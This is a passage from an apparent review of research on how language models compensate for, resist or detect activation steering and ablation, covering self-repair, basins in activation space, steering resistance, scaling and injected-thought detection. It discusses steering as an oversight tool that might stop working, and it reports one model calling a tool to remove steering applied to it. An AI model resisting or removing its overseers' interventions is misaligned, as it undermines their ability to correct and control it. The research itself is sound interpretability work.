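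The larger gap in the evidence concerns units that the study didn't examine. The selection could have missed a backup unit that stays uncoupled in the intact model and turns on only after damage, because such a unit might not write any recognisable true-or-false words. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule this out. They also measured only one token on one task, so the law hasn't been tested on a model that writes whole answers. The coupling doesn't depend on post-training, since the same units respond in the base versions of all four models.

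### The same test on GPT-2 Small

The researchers had chosen the units themselves, so they repeated the experiment on a circuit that others had already mapped. They returned to GPT-2 Small and the indirect object identification task. The partner prompt was the same sentence with the names exchanged. The core was the two name mover heads in layer 9. Ten other heads in the published circuit come after these two and could respond to changes in them.

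Seven of the ten heads followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. Five of them are heads that Wang and colleagues called backup name movers. L10H7, the copy suppression head, had by far the strongest slope, at −0.89, and the next strongest was −0.13. This agrees with McDougall and colleagues' account of L10H7. Heads too early in the network to receive the core's signal showed no reliable slope, as expected.

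Two of the other three heads barely responded to the core. The third, L11H10, had a clearly curved response, with its contribution falling and then rising as the signal weakened. L11H10 gets much of its information about the core through L10H7. When the experimenters controlled L10H7 together with the name movers, L11H10's response became nearly straight and its slope almost quadrupled, which showed that an indirect route had produced the curve. Researchers should therefore look for such routes before interpreting a curved response as active compensation for damage.

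The weights suggest the same mechanism as the copy suppression work. An attention head's query weights determine what it looks for. Coupling strength correlated strongly with how well these weights matched the core's output, but not with the weights that determine how other tokens match or what the head copies from them. A name mover therefore seems to affect later heads mainly by changing where they attend. The sample was only ten heads, so the correlation is suggestive and imprecise.

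### Beyond the natural range

Ahmad and colleagues limit their claim of the law to λ between +1 and −1. They report that past full inversion (λ = −1), the response saturates and most units no longer follow a straight line. Saturation would be evidence against a reaction that grows with the disturbance, because such a reaction should make the curve steeper.

In their own measurements, though, several of the strongest counterweights in Qwen and Mistral rise faster than their lines just past full inversion and only then level off. The clearest case is a neuron in Mistral's last layer, which lowers the margin on true statements by 1.93 logits in the intact model and by 1.47 with the core inverted. At λ = −3 it raises the margin by 0.23, but if the line had continued, it would lower the margin by about 1.2. This neuron is also the only strong unit whose line failed to predict the results at half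 doses.

The bend is weak evidence for active compensation because it appears only at such extreme disturbances, although it is in the direction that compensation would produce. It does show that a line fitted to small disturbances can badly underestimate the response to large ones.

### Basins in activation space

A separate line of research shifts the whole activation vector and measures how much the later layers change. Heimersheim and Mendel's *Interim research report* (2024) found that pushes to GPT-2's activations had little effect on later layers until they passed a certain size. Heimersheim and Mendel called this range a plateau and suggested that error correction might explain it, with later layers suppressing small deviations as noise. They also reported that pushes towards another real activation had more effect than random ones, but later said they had become less confident in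 that result.

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues moved in small steps from one prompt's activation to another's. The output hardly changed for most of the way, then changed sharply at a boundary. Randomly initialised models had no such stable regions. The boundaries became sharper during training and in larger models, so ordinary training produces these regions even when nobody trains the model to resist edits. A path between two prompts typically crossed one boundary, while hundreds or thousands of neuron gates changed sign along it, so the sharp change is not caused by a single gate. In *Activation plateaus* (2025), Shinkle and Heimersheim describe the same pattern and point out that it matters for steering.

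Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They propose that a model's layers draw activations towards "attracting basins", regions that produce coherent text. The mechanism would be passive, and they compare it to a dead trout, which can move upstream in turbulent water because of the shape of its body.

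**Circular probes.** To map the basins, the team took an activation x and rotated it through a full circle without changing its length. If u is a direction at right angles to x, the path is

c(θ) = |x| (u sin θ + x̂ cos θ),

where |x| is the length of x, x̂ is x scaled to length 1, and θ is the angle of rotation. They ran points along the circle through one or more layers and measured the speed, which is how far the output moves for each small step in angle. Where the speed is low, nearby inputs stay close together. Where it is high, the layers pull them apart.

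Suppose, with invented numbers, that the output moves 0.3 units per degree inside a basin and 3 units per degree at its boundary. A 10° rotation within the basin moves the output by 3 units. A 30° rotation that includes 10° at the boundary moves it by 0.3 × 20 + 3 × 10 = 36 units, so tripling the rotation multiplies its effect by twelve. On this account, small steering vectors have little effect because the activation stays in its basin, and larger ones change the behaviour because they move the activation across a boundary.

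**Natural and synthetic activations.** The team compared activations from real text with artificial ones in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. Some artificial activations pointed in random directions. Others matched the average and spread of each coordinate in real activations, and the most realistic also matched the correlations between coordinates. Real activations generally grew a little longer as they passed through a layer, while many of the artificial ones shrank. In each model's best layer, ranking activations by this change in length alone placed a real activation above one of the most realistic artificial ones at least 96% of the time. The ranking was much less accurate in some other layers.

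As the artificial activations passed through further layers, their growth in length came to resemble that of real activations. This is consistent with Finlayson and colleagues' interpretation that the model is correcting errors, but it doesn't show that an activation has recovered any particular meaning. The boundaries are better evidence of structure. Over a block of several layers, a band of high speed separated two real activations, whereas two artificial ones usually shared a single basin. Artificial activations don't all behave alike, though. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found no plateaus around activations assembled from sparse autoencoder latents.

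The word "attracting" slightly overstates what was measured. The probe compares the speed in one region with the speed in neighbouring regions, so a push inside a basin may spread less than it would elsewhere without shrinking in absolute terms.

**Refusal and compliance.** In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the researchers varied activations along the refusal direction during a harmless request ("Why is the sky blue?") and a harmful one ("How do I poison someone?"). Many of the resulting maps had two basins, one containing activations from the compliant answer and the other containing activations from the refusal. They then repeated the harmless request and moved only the activation of the answer's first token into the refusal basin. The model refused, and the activations of later tokens mostly fell in the refusal basin too.

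The later tokens may follow from the refusal's opening words, so the experiment doesn't show that an internal state persisted from the first token. The control described earlier, copying those words into an unsteered run, would settle this. The refusal maps illustrate individual responses, so they don't measure how often the edit works.

In the language experiment, Finlayson and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese by adding the difference between its average activations on the two languages. They compared a fixed steering strength with an adaptive method that chooses the strength for each token so that the activation lands at the lowest-speed point of the next basin. If basins affect behaviour, the adaptive method should work better.

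| Method, on web text unlike the text used for tuning | Next token is Chinese | Next token is clearly not Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed strength, untuned | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Fixed strength, tuned | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Strength chosen from the basins | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best possible strength for each token | 82.4% | 3.9% |

The adaptive method did better, as predicted, and it chose a strength without looking at the model's output. But most of the improvement over the untuned vector came from ordinary tuning. Using the basins raised the share of Chinese tokens by about 3 percentage points, and by only 1 point on text similar to the tuning data. The result supports the basins as a useful guide to where behaviour changes, but it doesn't show that steering works only by crossing a boundary.

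If a push is large enough to move the activation into another basin, the same funnelling keeps it there rather than returning it to the original one. Error correction of this kind would make weak steering less effective and strong steering more stable, without the model representing which behaviour was the original.

### Recovery from corrupted inputs

Typing errors, missing words and irrelevant text are common in ordinary prompts. If models learn to cope with such prompts, the same properties might also help them compensate for changes to their activations. Garg and Beck (2026) studied this in *Spontaneous Context Restoration* by corrupting the input to different degrees and following the effects through the layers.

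They first trained two small transformers, with 4 and 10 layers and no MLPs, to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. The training sequences contained no errors. At test time the researchers replaced 10 to 90% of the numbers and checked whether the model still predicted the correct next one. They also looked for heads responsible for the recovery by forcing some or all of the eight heads in one layer to attend equally to every earlier position. The accuracies for the 10-layer model, averaged over the choice of layer, were:

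| Numbers replaced with 0 | Intact model | 4 heads ablated | 6 heads ablated | All 8 heads ablated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 95% | 95% | 94% | 95% |
| 30% | 67% | 68% | 65% | 65% |
| 50% | 23% | 19% | 20% | 23% |

Recovery declines steadily as the corruption increases, and disabling a layer's attention patterns barely reduces it on average. Garg and Beck conclude that recovery relies on information that accumulates in the residual stream rather than on a specialised head. But individual layers could still be exceptions, since an average loss of 2 points across ten layers could be a loss of 20 points in one layer and none in the rest. The ablated heads also still pass on a blend of information from earlier positions.

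A sequence with 30% of its numbers missing still contains plenty of evidence for the rule that generated it, so the model may be inferring the answer from redundant information without repairing anything internally. The original training included no corrupted sequences, but it used 10% dropout for both models, so the experiment can't separate robustness that comes from next-number prediction from robustness that comes from dropout. Deliberate training on corrupted sequences had a much larger effect. The 10-layer model's accuracy originally fell to 50% when 40% of the numbers were corrupted. After fine-tuning on sequences with half of the numbers replaced by 0, it still had 50% accuracy with 90% corrupted. Fine-tuning barely changed its accuracy on clean sequences.

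Garg and Beck also tested five instruction-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They deleted, replaced or misspelled words in questions, or inserted irrelevant sentences, at rates from 10 to 100%. Deleting and replacing words did the most harm, and inserting irrelevant sentences did the least. The answer options on multiple-choice questions stayed intact, so a model could sometimes find the right answer with little information from the question.

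Copying activations from the clean run into the corrupted one produced a similar pattern in both kinds of model. In early layers, copying had the most effect at the damaged words. In later layers, it had more effect at undamaged positions, and by the last layers it mostly had an effect at the position where the model predicts the answer. So information moves away from the damage, as it would in any transformer that gathers context for a prediction.

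A simple classifier could identify corrupted prompts from their activations with near-perfect accuracy, even in early layers of the pretrained models. A model would need this kind of information to compensate actively. But its presence doesn't show that the model uses it, because a misspelled or scrambled sentence leaves many traces that a classifier can pick up. A direct test of whether the model uses them would be to erase those traces and check whether recovery gets worse.

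### Whether the line and the basins conflict

The straight line and the basin may be compatible, because the two experiments change and measure different things. They would conflict if they described the same curve over the same range, since a straight line has the same slope everywhere and a basin is flat in the middle and steep at the edge. Ahmad and colleagues change one or two neurons and measure another unit's contribution to a single answer, over a range in which the answer usually stays correct. Finlayson and colleagues rotate the whole activation by as much as 180° and measure how far the whole output moves several layers later. Nobody has worked out how many degrees of rotation a dose of λ = −1 amounts to. If the rotation is small, the doses may cover only a short stretch inside one basin, and almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short stretch.

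Garg and Beck took measurements at both scales. They moved the activation at the last position of a clean prompt towards its corrupted counterpart in quarter steps. At each step they compared the change in the answer's logit with a straight-line prediction based on the slope at the clean activation. The prediction was close at the first quarter step and much worse at the full step. At a quarter step, the error was about twice as large on prompts where the model failed to recover as on prompts where it recovered. At the full step it was about four times as large. In the last layers it reached six to eight times.

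Garg and Beck take this growing gap as evidence of greater curvature on the failed prompts. Constant curvature in both groups would not produce it alone, because both errors would grow with the square of the step and their ratio would stay constant. The response on failed prompts must therefore change more sharply further along the path. Crossing the edge of a basin could explain this, as could a larger displacement along a curve that has the same shape for every prompt. In either case, the response is nearly linear close to the clean activation but strongly nonlinear further away.

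Counterweights might help flatten a basin. For example, if the core's direct effect is 2 logits per unit of dose and the counterweights together offset 1.2, the answer moves by only 0.8 logits per unit, or 40% of what it would without them. An experimenter could test this by holding the counterweights at their intact values and repeating the circular probe. If they help flatten the basin, its floor should become steeper. Gemma would suit this test better than Llama because its counterweights are much stronger.

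Ahmad and colleagues found no sudden drop in the margin between λ = −1 and −3, where the models' average answer changes from correct to wrong, although the basin picture might lead one to expect one. Over four equal steps from λ = +1 to −7, Llama's margin on true statements fell by 2.07, 2.27, 2.48 and 2.70 logits. In Gemma and Qwen, the successive drops became smaller. The doses are too far apart to rule out a sudden drop between them, but the simplest interpretation is that an answer can change without the activation crossing a sharp boundary. "True" and "false" may share a basin, while refusal and compliance, or English and Chinese, lie in separate ones.

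Both accounts are passive, meaning that neither requires the model to detect a disturbance. The counterweight's slope and the basin's shape are set before anyone intervenes. The difference between them matters to an overseer who wants to correct for the lost effect. If the response is linear, a test at low strength shows how much stronger the steering vector needs to be. If it is a basin, the same test can suggest that the vector does almost nothing, and a modest increase in strength can then push the model into a different behaviour.

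## Experiments that steer a model while it writes

A model that writes a whole answer under steering can recover by reading its own text, which it can't do in single-token experiments. The best-known evidence of resistance to steering comes from whole answers, so interpreting it requires knowing how much of the recovery the text alone can explain.

### Steering towards an unrelated topic

McKenzie and colleagues asked five instruction-tuned models to explain everyday tasks, such as folding a fitted sheet. While each model answered, they added the direction of an unrelated sparse autoencoder latent to its residual stream at every token. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate a probability and boosted a latent for body positions. The model wrote about standing, sitting and lying, broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and then explained probability fairly well,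 apart from a stray mention of Snell's law from optics. The team uses the term "endogenous steering resistance" for a model returning to its task while the steering is still on.

Without steering, the models scored an average of 88 to 92 out of 100 on the 38 prompts. To make sure that a latent was off topic for a prompt, the experimenters excluded the 100 latents most active in the model's normal answer to it. Where the latents had labels, the experimenters also dropped the more abstract half, because it is hard to tell whether an answer has drifted towards an abstract topic such as diplomatic refusal.

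Weak steering barely changed the answers, and strong steering turned them into gibberish. For each latent, the experimenters therefore searched for the steering strength at which the model's first attempt scored 30 out of 100 on average. This calibration makes the damage about equal across models, but the steering strength can still differ, so the results can't show which model needs stronger steering to go off topic.

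Claude 4.5 Haiku graded the answers. It counted a new attempt only where the tested model explicitly started over, and it scored each attempt from 0 to 100. A recovery is a restart that improved the score. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers and recovered in 3.8%, so about half of its restarts helped. Llama-3.1-8B and the 2B, 9B and 27B versions of Gemma 2 restarted in at most 1.2% of answers and recovered in under 1%. There were no restarts in 7,892 trials without steering.

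The result does not depend on the judge, since four other judge models regraded a sample and all ranked Llama-3.3-70B first. It doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders either. When McKenzie and colleagues steered with activations from the titles of random Wikipedia articles instead, the recovery rate was 3.6%.

The measure misses any recovery that lacks a phrase like "let me try again". The team tried a second judge that looked for gradual returns to the topic, but it found recoveries in answers that had never left the topic. A human gave an average of 3.3 to answers that this judge rated at least 8 out of 10 for recovery, so the team dropped the judge.

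Differences in steering depth also weaken the comparison between models. The experimenters steered Llama-3.3-70B 41% of the way through its layers, but three of the four other models at about 60%. They chose the earlier layer partly because it gave clearer examples of recovery, and they suggest that steering there leaves more later layers to correct the disturbance. Depth can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma-2-27B rarely recovered when steered at 48%. But the sample has only one 70B model, so size, architecture and training all remain possible causes.

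In a separate sweep, the experimenters gave all latents the same strength and varied it in ten steps around the average calibrated value. Restarts were most common slightly below that value, at 2.7% of answers, and successful restarts peaked at 1.0%. Each step had only about 226 answers, so these peaks represent roughly six restarts and two recoveries, too few to locate the peak precisely. One would expect a peak somewhere in the middle, because weak steering leaves nothing to correct and strong steering leaves the model unable to write a coherent correction. The peak therefore doesn't show that a mechanism switches on at a particular strength.

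### Whether the text is enough

McKenzie and colleagues tested whether off-topic text alone triggers restarts. They copied the openings of Llama-3.3-70B's steered answers into unsteered runs of the same model, as if it had just written them.

| Off-topic opening | Steering | Runs | Restarted | Restarts that improved the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First 500 characters | Off | 200 | 7.0% | about 95% |
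| First 1,100 characters | Off | 192 | 13.5% | about 95% |
| First 1,500 characters | Off | 177 | 11.3% | about 95% |
| First 2,000 characters | Off | 109 | 11.9% | about 95% |
| None supplied | On throughout | not given | 2–3% | about 50% |

The unsteered model restarted more often than the steered one, and its restarts nearly always worked. The text is therefore enough to cause a restart, and we don't need to assume that the model detects the steering vector. If detecting the vector added to the text's effect, we would expect more restarts with steering on.

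The steered rate here is lower than the 7.4% in the main experiment because the control needed long off-topic openings, which excluded prompts where the model had corrected itself early. The table is weak evidence that steering suppresses restarts, because every run with a copied opening starts off topic, while a steered run may never leave the topic and so may have nothing to correct. Copying the same openings into runs with the steering left on would be a better test. The difference in success is easier to interpret because it concerns only runs that restarted. A model is much less likely to write a good second attempt while the vector is still pushing it off topic.

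### Staying on topic after the restart

A steered model that has restarted still has to finish the answer under the same push. Its own corrected sentences might be enough to keep it on topic, because a language model tends to continue in the way the recent text has begun. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues took 447 episodes of recovery in Llama-3.3-70B and compared three continuations under steering, using a simpler relevance score:

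- With no opening supplied, the continuation scored 8.7.
- After a clean on-topic opening, as long as the model's own corrected passage, it scored 30.4.
- The text that the model had actually written after its restart scored 54.5.

On-topic text accounts for about 22 of the 46 points between the lowest and highest scores. The team suggests three possible explanations for the rest: the model's own correction may guide it better than generic on-topic text does, restarting may trigger other internal mechanisms, or the model may use the disturbance itself as information about what to suppress. Only the last would clearly be active compensation.

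Selection could also produce the gap. The 447 episodes appear to be successful ones, since the study uses the term only for restarts that improved the answer, whereas the continuations after a supplied opening include both successes and failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that steered continuations after on-topic text score 55 half the time and 5 the other half. They would average 30 overall, but the successful half would average 55. A gap of the observed size could therefore appear even if the model's own correction had no special effect. The supplied opening may also have answered much of the question already, leaving the continuation less to add.

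An experimenter could fix both problems fairly simply by cutting each recovered answer shortly after the restart, generating the rest several times with steering on, and scoring all the results. If the average stayed near 54.5, selection would not be the explanation.

### Latents associated with self-correction

McKenzie and colleagues also searched Llama-3.3-70B for latents that contribute to restarts. They shuffled its unsteered answers to the 38 prompts, so that a question about omelettes might be paired with an answer about résumés. They then picked 26 latents whose activity differed between matched and mismatched pairs, and set all 26 to zero during steered answers. As a control, they did the same with three random sets of 26 latents that were active about as often and as strongly. They later repeated the test with 20 new prompts on subjects such as biology and history.

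| Latents set to zero | Answers | Restarted | Recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4,877 | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| The 26 selected latents | 4,875 | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| 26 random latents, three sets | 14,450 | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| None, new prompts | 239 | 9.6% | 5.0% |
| The 26 selected latents, new prompts | 238 | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| The 18 more active off topic, new prompts | 239 | 5.4% | 3.3% |
| The 8 more active on topic, new prompts | 240 | 4.6% | 2.9% |

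Removing the selected latents cut restarts by a quarter and hardly changed the first attempt. Removing random latents did not produce this drop. The selected latents therefore contribute to restarts, although three quarters of restarts still happen without them. There were too few recoveries on the new prompts to conclude much, with 12 under no ablation and 9, 8 and 7 in the other rows.

The team first called these latents off-topic detectors, then dropped the name. If they were detectors, removing the eight that are more active *on* topic should not have reduced restarts, but it appeared to reduce them at least as much as removing the other 18. Several of the 26 have labels related to hesitation, uncertainty or correcting a mistake. Ablating those may stop the model from writing "wait, that's not right" rather than from detecting an error, and the judge would count a missing restart in either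 case. The search also involved no steering. It selected latents that respond to a mismatch between a question and an answer, which a model can detect from the text.

In 146 recovered answers, the latents were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic passage as in answers that were right the first time, and their activity began to change before the written correction. But the comparison answers never went off topic, so this result doesn't show whether the activity predicts a restart or just accompanies off-topic text. A comparison with answers that drifted and stayed off topic would help distinguish the two.

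### Prompting and training for more restarts

When McKenzie and colleagues added an instruction to stop and return to the question after noticing any drift, the share of steered answers in which Llama-3.3-70B restarted rose from 7.4% to 31.7%, and the share in which it recovered rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. About half of the restarts still failed. The instruction had larger effects in larger models, which the team takes as a sign that the models already had machinery for self-monitoring. But larger models also tend to follow instructions better, and the judge counts the same behaviour that the models were told to produce, so the increase doesn't require machinery specific to steering.

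The team then tried to train the behaviour into Llama-3.1-8B. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write answers that wander off topic, admit the mistake and start again. During fine-tuning, they scored the model only on the admission and the corrected part, so that it wouldn't learn to wander. They mixed these examples with ordinary answers in nine proportions, from 10 to 90%, and recalibrated the steering strength for each resulting model.

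Training on more self-correction examples made the model restart more often under steering, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed flat. The model may have learned to write corrections without learning to improve its answers. Or the steering, which stays on during the second attempt, may limit even a model that is good at correcting itself. None of the training took place with steering on. Training with it on might teach the model to counteract the vector, which would be trained robustness rather than a learned way of phrasing corrections.

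### What would count as active compensation

To show active compensation here, an experiment would need to hold the text fixed and change only the edit, for example by running the model on the same tokens with and without the vector. If the later layers then opposed the vector by more than their standing response predicts, the text could not be the reason. McKenzie and colleagues did not run this test. Their controls show that the text is enough to explain the restart, but they leave part of the later recovery unexplained, so active compensation has been neither shown nor ruled out.

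*VERS* (2026), which presents a method for steering reasoning models, used a similar design for another purpose. It steered models to express less doubt by adding a vector at the paragraph breaks of long answers, about 36 times in one answer. It then ran 789 steered answers through the model twice with identical tokens, once with the edits and once without. The stored traces of earlier edits had very little effect on later tokens, so an edit probably influences the rest of the answer mostly through the words the model wrote at the time of the edit.

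The effect of the steering also did not fade over the answer. If resistance had built up as the model wrote, the later paragraphs should have drifted back towards their usual level of doubt, so this is evidence against growing resistance, at least for this vector. However, an answer with less doubt is still on topic, so it doesn't contain the sort of obvious mistake that sets off a restart.

*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) reports a more direct response to an edit. OLMo-2-32B was given a tool that removes steering. When steered with a vector for negative valence, the model called the tool on about 35% of turns at full strength and about 21% at half strength. It called the tool on 4 to 5% of turns with positive steering and about 7% with random directions. It sometimes called the tool in the same turn in which it denied having any experiences.

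How often the model removes a vector depends on what the vector represents. If the model were detecting disturbance in general, it should have removed random vectors about as often as meaningful ones. A vector that makes negative continuations more likely may also make a call to a reset tool more likely, in which case the call is an effect of the steering and not a defence against it. Fine-tuning can teach a model to detect steering, but that would not show that Llama-3.3-70B detects it unprompted.

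### Whether larger models are harder to steer

Llama-3.3-70B was the largest model in the comparison, and McKenzie's team connects its resistance with an earlier result on size. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered the 7B, 13B and 70B chat versions of Llama 2 towards and away from refusal. The models chose between a refusal and a harmful answer in multiple-choice questions. The experimenters steered one layer at a time, and the largest effect in each model shrank with size. They fitted the curve

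y = 0.081 + 2.4 · e^(−0.42x),

where y is the peak effect and x the number of parameters in billions.

The curve gives about 0.21 at 7 billion parameters, 0.09 at 13 billion and 0.08 at 70 billion, so almost all of the drop comes between the two smaller models. The formula has three free constants and only three points to fit, so a good fit is no evidence for its shape. Extrapolating from it to frontier models would be risky.

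Ali and colleagues suggest that larger models "drown out" the vector because more computation follows it. They did not test this, and a difference in relative strength could produce the same result. The residual stream has different typical lengths in different models, as Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, points out, so the same coefficient can be a large push in one and a small push in another. Raj therefore reports

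η = |αv| / r,

where |αv| is the length of the added vector and r the typical length of the residual stream at that layer. A vector of length 10 gives η = 0.2 if the stream has length 50, but only 0.1 if it has length 100. Ali and colleagues did not match this ratio across their models, and they list stronger vectors and steering at several layers as further work.

They also found that steering away from refusal worked better than steering towards it at all three model sizes. They attribute this to reinforcement learning, which had already moved the chat models close to maximum refusal and left little room to increase it. Such a limit makes a model look resistant even if nothing inside it opposes the steering vector.

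A newer comparison also favours the smaller model. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) steered OLMo-2 7B and 32B towards unfaithfulness to a source, toxicity, hallucination and sycophancy. They used four methods of finding the vector and ten steering coefficients, and scored the answers on a combination of steering success, coherence and varied vocabulary. In 16 pairings of concept and method, the 7B model did significantly better in 8 and the 32B model in 2. Since both models had the same coefficients, the 32B model may again have been steered less strongly relative to its activations. The study covers one model family, and Deshpande and colleagues describe the earlier evidence on size as contradictory.

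Some of that evidence supports the opposite conclusion. Daniel Beaglehole and colleagues steered 512 concepts in large open models, including versions of Llama and DeepSeek, and wrote that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable", according to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026). Deshpande's team used four methods of finding vectors, including this one, so the method alone doesn't explain the disagreement.

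Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found the same direction of change in five Pythia base models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The number of steerable concepts rose from 5 to 9 out of 23, and the average gain in the target word's probability rose from 1.1 to 3.7 percentage points. The number of steerable concepts and the concepts' accessibility to the model's output both levelled off between 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Billa measured only the next word, so these models could not recover by reading their own text.

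Billa's explanation is that simple steering works only when a layer represents the concept in a form that the model's output matrix can use directly, and that larger models represent more concepts this way. A larger model therefore has more concepts to steer towards, but the facts and habits that a vector has to overcome are probably also more firmly established in it. This may help to reconcile the results, since whether size appears to help or hinder steering could depend on what the experimenter uses the vector to do.

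### The Gemma 3 test and its critics

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, an informal blog post, tests whether a steering vector can make Gemma 3 models of different sizes answer a factual question wrongly. The author chose this task to resemble suppressing a model's belief that it is in a test. The models were asked what type of bird a caracara is (a falcon), and the vector was the difference between the activations for "owl" and "hawk" in an otherwise identical sentence. At each steering strength, the author measured how often the answer contained "owl" and how many of five simple Python problems the model failed.

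The author defines the viable steering window as the range of strengths that produce the wrong answer without ruining the coding score. The window was narrower in larger models, and the largest models became incoherent before they ever answered "owl". The author tried questions about Australia's capital and a planet only on the three smaller models, and the pattern was the same.

The test is hard to interpret for several reasons. The vector contrasts two wrong answers, so it raises "owl" relative to "hawk" and may do little about "falcon". The vectors for the other two questions avoid this problem because they contrast a wrong answer with the right one. A small model may also be less sure what a caracara is, which would give the right answer a smaller lead for the vector to overcome. And with five coding problems, one extra failure changes the score by 20 percentage points.

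Readers and the author raised further objections:

**Weak vectors.** One commenter compared the method to "14th-century surgery" and argued that better steering methods could develop alongside larger models. Another recommended steering at more layers. Billa's results support the concern about layers. Steering Gemma-2-2B from "London" to "Paris" worked at a late layer but had no effect at the middle layer, which is the usual choice. A third commenter reported no clear size limit for a learned method based on the structure of the weights, across Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. The author agreed that better methods might work but said oversight would then depend on continually finding new ones.

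The author suspects that larger models store facts more redundantly and across more layers, so one vector can't override every copy. In that case, the models tolerate the edit without compensating for it. The author also thinks that a clear, known fact may be harder to steer against than a vague inference such as "this is probably a test". If so, the result is weaker evidence about evaluation awareness than the post's title implies.

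**Activations outside their normal range.** Larger models may arrange their activations in more complicated shapes, so that adding a straight vector produces activations that ordinary text would not. The steering vectors in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) were much larger than the natural changes in its two models' activations. In the Llama model, only the vector for the intended task had much effect, scoring 0.82 against at most 0.09 for other directions of the same length. In the Qwen model, the intended vector scored 0.54, while three comparison vectors scored between 0.61 and 0.67. A vector that is too large can therefore change behaviour for reasons largely unrelated to its meaning. The study did not examine whether this problem grows with model size. Sharper boundaries between basins in larger models could also narrow the window.

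One commenter also suggested that Google might have trained the Gemma models in a way that blocks simple steering. The author thought this unlikely because Gemma exists partly for this kind of research.

Raj defines the viable window more strictly. For each behaviour, Raj chose the strength that had the largest effect while keeping losses on three benchmarks within a set limit, then tested that choice on new questions. With a limit of 1 percentage point, only 37.5% of the chosen settings still had their effect and stayed within the limit. With a limit of 3 points, 72.7% did. The four models all had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the study can't show whether the window narrows with size. The same procedure could show this if it used models of several sizes from one family, with the layer chosen separately for each, the strength expressed relative to the residual stream, and questions that the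 unsteered models answer with equal confidence.

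## Comparisons of models before and after post-training

All the models in the restart experiments were post-trained, while most of those in the earlier ablation studies were base models. The studies also differ in their edits, tasks and measures, so comparing their results can't show what post-training adds. Isolating its effect requires comparing the same model before and after post-training, under the same edit. Researchers have done this for self-repair, for the ability to report an added vector and, less thoroughly, for steerability.

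### Self-repair in base and post-trained versions

Ahmad and colleagues repeated their dose experiment on the base versions of their four instruction-tuned models. They disturbed the same core neurons and measured the same later units. They kept only statement pairs that both versions classified correctly, which left 240 pairs for Llama and 423 to 535 for the others. Both versions received the same plain-text prompt, without the chat format normally used for assistants, so only the weights differed.

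The same units respond in both versions, and the four that the team highlights in Qwen rank in the same order. To compare the size of the response, the team divided the margin that the units restored by the margin that the disturbance destroyed. The table gives these shares, the total strength of the verdict, and the contribution of one strong counterweight at the largest dose (λ = −7). The logits are totals over true and false statements.

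| Model | Verdict, base → post-trained | Share restored, base | Share restored, post-trained | One counterweight, base → post-trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.0 → 8.4 | not given | not given | +0.09 → +0.28 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8 → 9.8 | 11–13% | 6–9% | +3.79 → +3.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2 → 18.9 | 22–27% | 9–10% | +7.15 → +8.74 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.8 → 12.4 | 24–25% | 8–11% | +1.65 → +3.00 |

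In the three families with reported shares, the base model restored a larger share of the damage than the post-trained model did. The share fell after post-training because the verdict grew much more than the counterweights' effects. Ahmad and colleagues report that, in absolute terms, these effects grew in Qwen and Mistral and stayed about the same size in Gemma. In Mistral, the verdict became about seven times as strong, while the contribution of the counterweight in the table less than doubled. The effects of Llama's four highlighted units also grew after post-training, but they all remained tiny.

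A model can therefore compensate for a smaller share of the loss and still keep a larger lead for its answer. In a hypothetical example, a base model's answer leads by 2 logits, loses 1 and regains 25% of that loss, which leaves a lead of 1.25. The post-trained model's answer leads by 10, loses 5 and regains only 10% of that loss, which leaves a lead of 5.5.

The team found the core neurons and the later units in the post-trained models, then measured the same ones in the base models. The base models could have other counterweights that the experiment missed, in which case their true shares would be higher. The contributions at the largest dose also come from far outside the natural range, where the straight-line law no longer holds. A more basic limit is that base models can already judge simple facts, so the comparison doesn't show what happens with behaviours that post-training creates,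 such as refusal.

### Detecting an injected vector

To actively compensate for a disturbance, a model must register it, and some models can report when a researcher has added a vector to their activations. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced a test of this ability in 2025. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named about 20% of the added concepts, with almost no false alarms. Macar and colleagues used the same test on open models to find out where the ability comes from (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, 2026).

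They computed steering vectors for 500 concepts, such as bread or justice, using 100 unrelated words as the baseline. They told the model that they would inject a "thought" on half of the trials, added the vector on some trials, and asked whether the model detected anything. Another language model graded the answers and counted a detection only if the answer was coherent.

The base version of Gemma3-27B claimed to detect a thought on 42.3% of trials without an injection and on 39.5 to 41.7% of trials with one, at strengths up to 4, so its answers did not indicate whether a thought had been injected. The instruction-tuned version had no false alarms and detected 38% of injections at strength 4. If post-training had only made the model more reluctant to answer "yes", both rates should have fallen, but the detection rate stayed about the same. Detection still depended heavily on the concept.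 The model detected garlic on every trial and silk on none, and it never detected 63 of the 500 concepts.

The OLMo-3.1-32B model lets researchers locate the change more precisely, because its developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning left more false alarms than detections. The ability first appeared after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The loss for each pair is

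−log σ(β[(log p(w) − log p₀(w)) − (log p(l) − log p₀(l))]),

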